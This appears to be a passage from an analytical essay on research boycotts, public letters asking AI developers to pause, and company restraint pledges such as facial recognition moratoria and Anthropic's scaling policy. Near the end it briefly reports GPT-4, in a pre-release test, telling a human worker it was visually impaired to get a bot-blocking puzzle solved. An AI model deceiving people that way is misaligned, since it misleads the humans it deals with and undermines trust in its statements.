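Elsevier's one visible concession was to withdraw its support for the Research Works Act, an American bill to restrict open access to research. It did so before the end of February 2012, less than six weeks after the blog post. Journals take months to review and publish a paper, so the boycott could hardly have reduced the number of papers in Elsevier's journals by then. The company was probably reacting to bad publicity, and withdrawing support for a bill was much easier than changing its prices.

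The rest of the demand was vague. Nobody had defined a radical change, so neither Elsevier nor the signatories could tell when the boycott should end. Signatories also accused Elsevier of forcing libraries to buy journals in bundles. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Mysteries of the Elsevier Boycott* (2012) disputed this, saying that libraries could subscribe to any journal separately, although the bundles were so cheap per journal that librarians might feel they had no choice.

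### How many signatories kept their word

More than 80 per cent of signatories had promised not to publish with Elsevier. Four years later, three Belgian psychologists, Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016), checked whether signatories had kept that promise. For *On the Cost of Knowledge*, they searched for everything that about 500 signatories in chemistry and 500 in psychology had published since signing.

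| What the search found | Share of signatories |
|---|---|
| Published only with other publishers | 37% |
| Published at least once with Elsevier | 23% |
| Published nothing | 19% |
| Could not be identified | 21% |

Among signatories who had published something, 38 per cent (23 divided by 60) had broken the pledge by publishing with Elsevier. Among all signatories, 29 per cent of the chemists and 17 per cent of the psychologists had done so.

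Heyman and colleagues think the 38 per cent figure is probably too harsh. The first and last authors usually decide where a paper goes, and many signatories were listed in the middle. Signatories were the sole, first or last author in about a third of cases in chemistry and just over half in psychology. Some may not have known that Elsevier owned the journal, which had once happened to Gowers too. Others published in journals that were free to read, which was arguably what the campaign wanted.

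Other limits of the study make the figure too low. It missed papers that Elsevier's journals had rejected or were still reviewing. It did not count people as breaking the promise when the submission date was unclear, and it covered at most four years of a promise that had no end date.

The study also has no comparison with people who did not sign, so it can't show how much the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. If Elsevier published a quarter of the papers in a field, a researcher who wrote four papers without caring who published them would have a 68 per cent chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of publishing at least one with Elsevier. A rate of 38 per cent would then suggest that many signatories were trying to avoid Elsevier. But they may have disliked it enough to do so without the pledge, in which case the pledge changed less.

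The signatories' names and papers were public, so outsiders could find those who broke their promise. Finding them meant searching several databases and personal websites, and a fifth of the sample could not be traced. The study published percentages, not names. A signatory who returned to Elsevier therefore ran some risk of a colleague noticing, but little risk of a penalty.

Heyman and colleagues explain the broken promises as a social dilemma. A researcher might hope that everyone else will boycott Elsevier until it has to change, while still publishing in its prestigious journals themselves. As in the prisoner's dilemma, confidence that others will comply doesn't make cheating less attractive to such a researcher.

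### The refusal to work with *Nature Machine Intelligence*

In 2018 machine learning researchers pledged to boycott *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that Springer Nature planned to launch in January 2019 and charge readers for. Thomas Dietterich, a former executive editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, posted the pledge not to submit to it, review for it or edit it, according to Motherboard's *AI Researchers Are Boycotting Nature’s New Machine Intelligence Journal*. More than 2,000 people had signed by 1 May, when Retraction Watch published *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018), and about 3,000 had signed by mid-May. Price (2018) notes in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* that the researchers also objected to journals that are free to read but charge their authors.

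This promise was easier to keep than a promise to avoid Elsevier. In 2001 the editorial board of *Machine Learning* had resigned to found a journal that was free for both readers and authors, and by 2018 almost all the main machine learning conferences were also free to read and publish in. Researchers who gave up the new journal still had every outlet that mattered for their careers, which probably helps explain why so many signed so quickly.

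It also meant that the new journal did not have to rely on them. Its editors replied on Twitter that it could "co-exist" with the free journals by connecting different fields and publishing interdisciplinary work, according to The Next Web's *Here’s why thousands of AI researchers will boycott a science journal*. A biologist who uses machine learning might welcome a journal with *Nature* in its name and might never have heard of the pledge.

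The journal has done well. *Anniversary AI reflections* (Ferruz, Zitnik and Oudeyer, 2024), published in January 2024 for the journal's fifth anniversary, gathered the views of researchers who had recently written for it. According to LetPub, a commercial website, the journal publishes about 154 articles a year and ranks sixth of 570 journals in artificial intelligence. According to Journal Metrics, its recent articles were cited an average of 21 times each in a year. Both sites are of uncertain quality, but even if their figures are some way off, the boycott clearly did not leave the journal short of good papers. It needed only a few a week, and they could come from anywhere in the world.

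The pledge opposed the journal as an "outlet of record" for machine learning, and researchers still publish much of the field's most important work at the free conferences. The signatories could claim this as a more modest success, but those conferences were already dominant in 2018, so it might have happened without a boycott. Nobody seems to have checked the signatories' publications, as Heyman and colleagues did for the Elsevier boycott.

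### Toby Walsh and the Korean weapons laboratory

The boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) was the smallest of the four and ended the fastest. In early 2018 KAIST opened a centre for military uses of AI with Hanwha Systems, a Korean arms company. Korean newspapers reported that the centre was working on unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters, according to Times Higher Education. Researchers abroad were also worried about Hanwha, which they said had developed cluster munitions and an autonomous sentry robot.

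CGTN's *AI experts call for boycotting S. Korea university on developing ‘killer robots’* reports that Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, had been asking KAIST since early March to explain the centre's work. He then organised an open letter. Its signatories, who included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, vowed to "boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until its president gave assurances about the centre, according to Crowder (2018). They wanted him to confirm that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

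The letter became public on 4 April. KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, promptly said that the university did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons or "killer robots". He added that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on weapons that lacked meaningful human control. The researchers called off the boycott on 9 April, as Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) reports. Only 56 people had signed the letter, though they came from 30 countries (Conn, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*, 2018).

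In his letter, Walsh asked for something one named person could provide in an afternoon, and he stated what would end the boycott. Elsevier's critics had done neither. The threat was also awkward for KAIST, because a university that wants international standing needs foreign researchers to visit, host its staff and write papers with it. The signatories risked losing little more than a few joint projects.

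Shin's assurance was also easy to give. KAIST had already denied working on autonomous weapons when a journalist asked about the letter before its release, so he may only have repeated what the university had always planned. Walsh told reporters that KAIST had "responded appropriately" but that he still had "a few question marks" about its intentions, according to Fortune (2018).

Those questions were hard to settle from outside, because the centre stayed open and nobody seems to have gained a right to inspect it. The assurance also depended on the vague phrase "meaningful human control". If an armed quadcopter chose a target by itself and gave its operator five seconds to stop the attack, engineers could disagree about whether that counted as human control. KAIST could also develop navigation or image recognition for an unarmed vehicle, and Hanwha, which had made no such promise, could later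 put the same software in a weapon.

So the boycott produced a public commitment but no evidence of whether KAIST kept it. The commitment still had some value, because a leak or published paper contradicting it would have embarrassed KAIST's president personally and given the 56 researchers a reason to resume the boycott.

### When someone else will do the work

In the stag hunt, restraint becomes more attractive as more rivals join in, but in a boycott it can become less attractive if other people are waiting to take the signatories' places. SDI could fund about 300 of its 3,000 proposals. If a thousand applicants had withdrawn on principle, the chance of a grant would have risen from 10 to 15 per cent for those who remained.

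Disapproval from colleagues can outweigh that advantage, but only for people who care what those colleagues think. The SDI pledge reached most physicists in the leading departments but far fewer engineers. Heyman and colleagues extrapolate from their sample that about 5,000 researchers in all fields were clearly keeping the Elsevier pledge, which they call "a drop in the ocean" compared with the number of scientists in the world. Researchers may also replace boycotters without disagreeing with them, because they haven't heard of the boycott or need a publication more than the signatories do.

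The boycotts had more influence when the signatories withheld something others could not supply. KAIST could have found 56 other AI researchers to work with, but it could not easily have replaced the good opinion of leading researchers. SDI's managers had plenty of applicants, but they could not use the prestige of departments where most physicists had publicly refused to take part. Famous signatories matter more in such cases than when a boycott aims to create a labour shortage.

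An AI company's most skilled researchers may be harder to replace than a publisher's authors. But the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did not say they would stop work, so their statement was not a test of this. If staff at only one company refused to build a model, some of them might end up building a similar one at a rival.

Organisations can avoid part of the replacement problem by acting for everyone who might otherwise defect. In 2015 the association of Dutch universities began its own boycott of Elsevier and asked academics who edited the company's journals to resign. Soon afterwards Elsevier agreed to make articles by Dutch scientists free to read, though only gradually, and critics thought the universities had settled for too little. Elsevier could replace individual authors and editors, but the association negotiated for a whole country's universities, which Elsevier could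 not replace as customers.

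## Public letters asking AI developers to stop, 2023–2025

The researchers who boycotted Elsevier and KAIST withheld their own cooperation. Three public statements about AI between 2023 and 2025 drew far more attention, but their signatories did not promise to give up anything. The first was a request for a six-month pause, the second a warning about human extinction with no specific request, and the third a call for a ban.

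### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It wanted the labs and independent experts to use that time to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would oversee. The pause had to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and if the labs could not arrange one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue, as could the use of models already on the market, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

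A developer that wanted to comply would have struggled to tell what it had to stop. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, made this complaint in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. FLI wrote in its FAQs that the limit applied to models "larger" than GPT-4. But a smaller model can be more powerful if its developer trains it for longer or on better data, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size.

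The limit would also have held back some companies much more than others. No rival had publicly matched GPT-4, so OpenAI would have had to stop at once, while Google and Anthropic could have gone on training until they caught up. Some people suspected that this was the letter's purpose, because Elon Musk had signed it and his foundation was a major donor to FLI. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and later fallen out with it. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist and FLI president, called the suspicion "quite hilarious" and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

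Berg's co-signatories could put off their own experiments and had a meeting planned, whereas few of FLI's signatories could have stopped a frontier training run, and FLI set no date for the labs to meet.

### True and false signatures

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when the press reported it on 29 March. They included Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque, and engineers from Google and Meta, according to ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023).

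Some of the names were false. Gorrell reports in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared at the top of the list journalists saw before publication. FLI removed them and said it had tightened its checks, but after publication Altman's name reappeared, and so did a new entry for the rapper Ja Rule. Readers of *FLI open letter*, a discussion on LessWrong, noticed an entry for Xi Jinping with his country's name misspelt, and another for Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who opposed the letter. FLI then stopped displaying new names until it could check them, and said it had verified those near the top.

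The false signature in Altman's name was probably the most damaging, because his company had the most to lose. A rival that believed he had signed would have had good reason to expect restraint, and then to doubt the rest of the list once it learned he hadn't. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell privately that they did not trust any of the list.

The total number of signatures is also uncertain. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports more than 50,000 after less than two months, but FLI's page showed 31,810 in August 2026. The higher figure may include signatures that FLI had not yet checked.

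### How developers and critics replied

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, explained on a podcast why he wouldn't be the first to pause AI development. The interviewers asked why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to stop (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*). He replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no way to make a pause effective without governments. A developer in a stag hunt would give this answer, but so might one in a prisoner's dilemma that intended to continue whatever others did.

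Others doubted that a pause could include China. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI who left Google that spring to warn about its dangers, said that the research would happen in China if it did not happen in America (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). The Center for Data Innovation, a group backed by Google, Cisco and eBay, made a similar argument. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called the pause "not plausibly implementable".

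FLI also lost potential allies. It cited a well-known paper on the harms of large language models by Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. All three criticised the letter, and Mitchell objected that it ignored harms AI was already causing. Tegmark answered that FLI took both current and future risks seriously and that citing researchers did not imply they endorsed the letter. These critics had wanted restraints on AI companies for years, but they did not want to join a campaign against a danger they thought imaginary or remote.

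### What happened during the six months

OpenAI may have done part of what FLI asked. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. But he said he disagreed with the letter's approach, so there is little reason to think it influenced him. Outsiders had no way to check his statement, and OpenAI did not present it as a commitment that rivals could match.

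Google, by contrast, announced in May that it was training Gemini. When it released the model in December, it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2 in July, but both were generally weaker than GPT-4 and so probably fell below FLI's limit.

Musk had registered an AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March, two weeks before the letter's date. The Inquirer's *Elon Musk Open Letter Urges Pause On AI* reported that rumours he wanted to build a rival to ChatGPT had been circulating since February. He announced xAI publicly in July and released its first model, Grok, in November. Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so Musk did not strictly break the pause he had called for. But he would have gained from a rule that stopped OpenAI while xAI caught up.

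In June he told a conference in Paris, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause", and said he had wanted to put his view on record. He had warned about AI for years and may well have meant it. But rivals could not tell from his signature whether he would hold back.

### Why experts signed a letter they did not believe in

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred with public email addresses and nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and interviewed 21 people. Their course paper was not peer reviewed, and the quarter or so who replied may not be typical.

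Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe that anybody who signed expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi said he "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory had not read the whole text. Most did not fear catastrophe and worried more about disinformation, lost jobs or the power of a few companies.

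They did agree that AI was developing too fast and wanted to say so publicly. Some hoped to make regulators act, while others wanted the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave cautious companies "some cover". He believed these companies had slowed down since, but admitted he could not know how fast they would have moved without the letter.

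If these replies are representative, the list was good evidence that many experts were worried, but not that they expected companies to stop, which is the expectation the stag hunt depends on. Pichai had already said publicly that he thought the organisers intended a "conversation starter", so a developer deciding whether to wait for its rivals would have noticed that even the campaign's supporters did not expect companies to stop.

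### The one-sentence statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not specify who should act or what they should do.

The heads of three leading developers signed: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. So did Hinton, Bengio, senior people at Microsoft and professors at Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader from Meta signed, and that the organisers had confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. These checks avoided the problem FLI had with false names.

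Hinton and Gates, who had both criticised the pause, signed this statement, as did two co-founders of xAI. Signing didn't require any of them to change their mind, because a person can think that AI might kill everyone and still think that their own company should build it first.

The organisers wanted to create common knowledge that many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and they succeeded. But nobody could tell from the signatures what the companies would do next, and all three went on training more powerful models.

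Because signing required so little, some observers suspected the companies of advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy. An executive who says a product could end humanity is also saying that it will be very powerful, which may attract investors. Marketing doesn't explain why professors signed, since they had nothing to sell. Such a warning is also an odd way to attract customers, and it invites regulation. Still, an executive could have signed the sentence out of either fear or cynicism.

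### Why a broad statement says little about conduct

An open letter usually loses signatories as it becomes more specific. If 80 per cent of a group accept any given clause, and their views on different clauses are independent, only 33 per cent will accept every clause in a letter with five.

Support from more people helps show that a worry is respectable. But a rival's signature gives a developer little reason to expect the rival to hold back if a rival that intends to race would sign too.

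Suppose a developer thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to hold back. If the rival would sign the sentence on extinction with a probability of 90 per cent whatever it intends to do, its signature leaves the developer's estimate at 50 per cent. Now suppose the text is a pledge to pause, which the rival would sign with a probability of 60 per cent if it meant to hold back and 10 per cent if it meant to race. If the rival signs, the developer's estimate rises to about 86 per cent (0.30 divided by 0.35), well above the two thirds needed in the stag hunt.

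In this example the rival signs the pledge only 35 per cent of the time, and if it refuses, the estimate falls to about 31 per cent. An organiser who asks for a real commitment therefore risks showing everybody that the companies are unwilling. That may be one reason to start with a weak statement, although the organiser then has to follow it with a stronger one.

FLI's letter of March 2023 had plenty of content, but a signature on it did not reliably show agreement. Vardi mostly disagreed with the text he signed, so his signature could not show that he supported a six-month pause. Even signatories who agreed with every word were only asking the labs to stop and made no pledge to stop anything themselves.

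### The call to prohibit superintelligence

FLI launched a third statement on 22 October 2025. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

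In 2023 FLI had asked the labs to pause, and governments to step in if they did not. The prohibition in the new statement would presumably need governments from the start, so the statement was hardly a call for voluntary restraint. It also did not cover current products or the next round of models, unless one of them might become superintelligent.

The signatories were politically much more diverse than before. They included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Prince Harry, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders and five Nobel laureates also signed. So did Bengio and Hinton, although Hinton had thought the six-month pause made no sense.

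The signatories FLI publicised did not include the head of any frontier developer. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had all signed the sentence on extinction, were absent. Few businesses depended on mirror bacteria, but by 2025 AI companies were openly trying to build superintelligence, and Meta had named a division after it. Chief executives who signed would therefore have been calling for a ban on what their own companies were trying to build.

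Signatories read the text in different ways. Stuart Russell of Berkeley said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. Congressman Don Beyer explained his signature by saying that developers and policymakers must consider the danger, which falls well short of a prohibition. According to Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, signed although he would have written a different statement. Zvi took the text to rule out any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence. That rule would be workable if people agreed on the chance, but developers and their critics do not. The signatories also did not say who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus or how to measure public support.

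In a poll of Americans that FLI released at the same time, 64 per cent said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The other 95 per cent would include people who wanted light regulation and people who had no opinion, so the poll does not support Tegmark's conclusion that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence.

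More than 800 public figures had signed the statement at its launch, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*, and the total passed 15,000 the same day. Zvi counted 32,214 signatures within days, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000. FLI's website showed 134,015 in both June and August 2026, so either people had stopped signing or the counter had stopped updating. That total was about four times the pause letter's. Another hundred thousand signatures from the public may impress a politician, but they don't help Anthropic predict what OpenAI will do.

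### Whether the letters failed

Developers did not pause, as the letter of March 2023 had asked them to. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Tegmark says that he had not expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He credits the letter with prompting Senate hearings and making politicians comfortable asking about the subject.

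Tegmark's account of the letter's goal is hard to check because he gave it after the letter had missed its stated goal. But the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed a few weeks after the letter came out described similar aims, which makes his account more believable.

It is less clear whether the letter caused the change. ChatGPT had come out four months earlier and GPT-4 that same month, and politicians would probably have held hearings about them without the letter. Tegmark also says that opinion polls changed after the letter, and cites one in which two thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. That figure cannot show a change without a comparable poll from before March 2023.

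The evidence of influence is better for the one-sentence statement. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual speech to the European Parliament. That November, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, which focused on extreme risks. Politicians could easily repeat the statement because it asked for nothing, which probably helped.

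The policies that followed mostly required developers to share information. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to notify the government when they trained models using more than a certain amount of computing power. FLI had asked for oversight of powerful systems in its letter, but so had many others. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Several companies also published voluntary safety frameworks, in which they set their own conditions for holding back.

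The letters probably made it easier to talk about slowing down, and by July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier companies were willing to ask for the means to do it. The first letter may also have done some harm. After Musk and Tegmark both said they had never expected a pause, companies had a reason to treat the next appeal as a bid for attention too.

### Whether a pause in 2023 would have been useful

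In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that the idea of stopping "made little sense back then" and asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares trying to solve their alignment problems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

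*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument, so the view is not just hindsight from a man whose company would have had to join the pause. The essay says that researchers who worked on alignment mainly from theory, before they had powerful models to test, achieved very little, and predicts that research would stall again during a pause.

Tegmark had given a different answer to Amodei's question in September 2023. He wanted to give governments time, because technology was moving much faster than policymaking. FLI's letter also proposed writing common safety rules and setting up outside audits, neither of which required a model that could deceive anyone. Amodei partly concedes the point in the same passage when he says more time for public deliberation "is surely a good thing", which would have been equally true in 2023.

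Amodei's description of the early models is also slightly too strong. In a test before its release, GPT-4 told a human worker that it had a visual impairment so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Researchers had set up the situation and helped the model, so Amodei could fairly say that this was not significant deception. But the incident gave safety researchers something to study, and FLI's pause would have let them keep studying GPT-4.

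Still, six months would probably not have been enough for governments. In September 2026, three and a half years after the letter, Altman was still saying that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. A six-month pause in 2023 might also have delayed the models of 2026 by less than six months, since chips would have kept improving and developers could have trained larger models as soon as it ended. Amodei is probably right that a month of delay is more useful for technical research now than it was then. But for writing rules and arranging audits, an early start would have been at least as useful, and companies could have begun that work in 2023 without pausing.

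## Company promises to hold back, and what became of them

Most people who signed the public letters were asking others to stop. Companies have also made promises about their own conduct. In June 2020, three large rivals made similar promises within four days.

### Facial recognition and the police

Facial recognition software identifies people by comparing images of their faces. Civil liberties groups had long objected to police using it, partly because it was sometimes less accurate for people with darker skin in experiments. After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, in May 2020, protests against police violence spread across the United States.

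IBM moved first, on 8 June 2020, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software", according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Peters (2020), in *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology*, adds that the company would also stop researching it.

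On Wednesday Amazon barred police from using Rekognition, its facial recognition software, for a year, but exempted groups that look for missing children and trafficking victims. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, the company said it hoped the ban "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". On Thursday Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company would not sell facial recognition software to US police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights".

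Microsoft gave up very little at the time. Smith said it had no US police departments as customers for its facial recognition software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Amazon did have police customers, so it had more to lose, but it promised to hold back for only a year. IBM made the broadest promise, but the business involved reportedly earned it little.

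All three companies faced the same protests in the same week, so IBM's example may be only part of why the other two acted, although Smith did praise IBM and Amazon. Campaigners had also been pressing Amazon for years, and its shareholders had voted on proposals about Rekognition on 27 May, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. IBM's letter may have affected when Amazon acted more than whether it did.

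Smith also warned that if every responsible company left the market, less scrupulous ones would take it over. Clearview AI, a start-up that let police search billions of photographs, kept selling to them, so the police could still buy elsewhere. The organisers of the boycotts faced the same difficulty.

In May 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium until further notice, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). In January 2024 it emerged that the FBI was using Rekognition. Amazon replied that the moratorium had only ever covered police departments that compared faces in criminal investigations. Computer Weekly checked archived copies of Amazon's terms for *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* and found the words "criminal investigations" only in copies from 26 June 2020 onwards, sixteen days after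 Amazon announced the moratorium. The US Department of Justice had described the FBI's project as a search for things such as weapons and explosives in images, which doesn't require facial recognition, but the FBI would not say whether it had access to the face features.

Other doubts concern sales that the wording of the promise doesn't cover. According to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*, a former employee alleges in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to UK law enforcement, while Amazon insists that it has kept its word. Biometric Update's *Amazon’s quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance* describes how Amazon's cloud division has also promoted other companies' surveillance tools to American police, including face tracking from Veritone.

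IBM returned to the market in 2023 with a $69.8 million contract to build a biometric database for the British government. Wilding reports in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that police and immigration officers would eventually be able to match one photograph against many stored ones. IBM had said in September 2020 that this kind of matching was the most likely to serve mass surveillance. The company denied any conflict, saying the system could not take in video and was not "general purpose". Krishna's letter had used that phrase, but few readers in 2020 probably thought it left room for a police database. IBM removed the letter from its website in early 2022, according to TechSpot's *IBM vowed to dial back facial recognition tech*.

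As far as outsiders can tell, Microsoft has kept its promise best. In September 2026 its product terms still barred US police departments from using its facial recognition service. By 2024 Microsoft had also barred police anywhere in the world from using the service for real-time recognition on mobile cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. Microsoft had tied its promise to a law, so it could not simply let it lapse after a year or drop it when a rival returned to the market.

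None of the three companies made its promise depend on what the others did. They could each act alone because police sales were a small part of their business. A frontier developer that stops training gives up the product its whole business depends on.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional promises. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards against misuse and theft before it went further. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL.

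The promise to pause followed from this. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of stronger models if their capabilities grew faster than the company could put the required safeguards in place, a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reads it as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. Such a pause would have had a clearer start and finish than the six months FLI asked for, although Anthropic's own staff would have decided when it started and ended.

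Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy the policy. Anthropic (2026) says OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so "within a few months". OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, but Google DeepMind didn't publish its Frontier Safety Framework until May 2024. They also had other reasons to act. Before its summit in November 2023, the British government had asked leading developers to publish safety policies, and METR was pitching the same idea to companies. Anthropic's example probably made it easier for the others to adopt such policies, but they may well have written something similar without it.

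At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

Taken literally, this was a promise by most of the industry to stop under certain conditions. But each company set its own levels and judged whether its models had reached them, so it could keep its word by choosing a level that no model would reach for years. The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several did, and others missed the date without penalty.

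Anthropic's policy did change how the company acted. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest model would not help novices with chemical or biological weapons, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The safeguards were ready, so the company did not have to pause.

Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet eight days before activating it, by revising the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that few employees would be capable of such a theft and that the relevant dangers mostly did not depend on one. That may be right, but Anthropic made this judgement just before it needed the easier standard.

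### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The more demanding safeguards are in the industry recommendations, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

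Anthropic gives three reasons for making the change when it did. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And a single company probably could not meet the highest standards. The research organisation RAND, for instance, had said that security able to resist the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

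Anthropic learned the first and third of these from trying, or could at least claim to have. But anyone could have made the argument about careless rivals in 2023, and many people did. Anthropic also concedes that no such situation had yet arisen. It gave up the promise before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, so nobody knows what it would have done.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It says the goals are "not hard commitments". Outside experts will review the risk reports in some circumstances.

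### Holden Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. He is married to Anthropic's president, which gives him a large financial interest in the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he thinks unilateral promises to pause were never a good idea, and he doesn't present the change as a regrettable necessity.

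Karnofsky wanted to push companies to prepare safeguards in time, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was not one of the main goals. METR's original proposal suggested an escape clause that would let a company carry on if its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else. The company would have to admit openly that its own work was no longer safe.

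He thinks the first goal was partly achieved. Making a model resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick it into giving forbidden answers) required help from many teams with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the policy. He thinks people helped mostly because management had publicly declared a goal and would be embarrassed to miss it. If he is right, a company could drop the threat of a pause and keep much of the policy's benefit.

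Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the next safeguards ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have badly damaged the company. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

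This is a serious problem with the old policy, and it would affect any company that promises to stop based on its own tests. But it is a better argument against letting the company run the tests than against the promise. An embedded evaluator with no shares in Anthropic would not face the same pressure.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by Anthropic would have alarmed anyone else. The company activated ASL-3 because it could not show that the danger was low, but more than nine months later, after a large and costly trial, it could not show that the danger was high either. A company that stopped in this "grey zone" might seem to be raising a false alarm.

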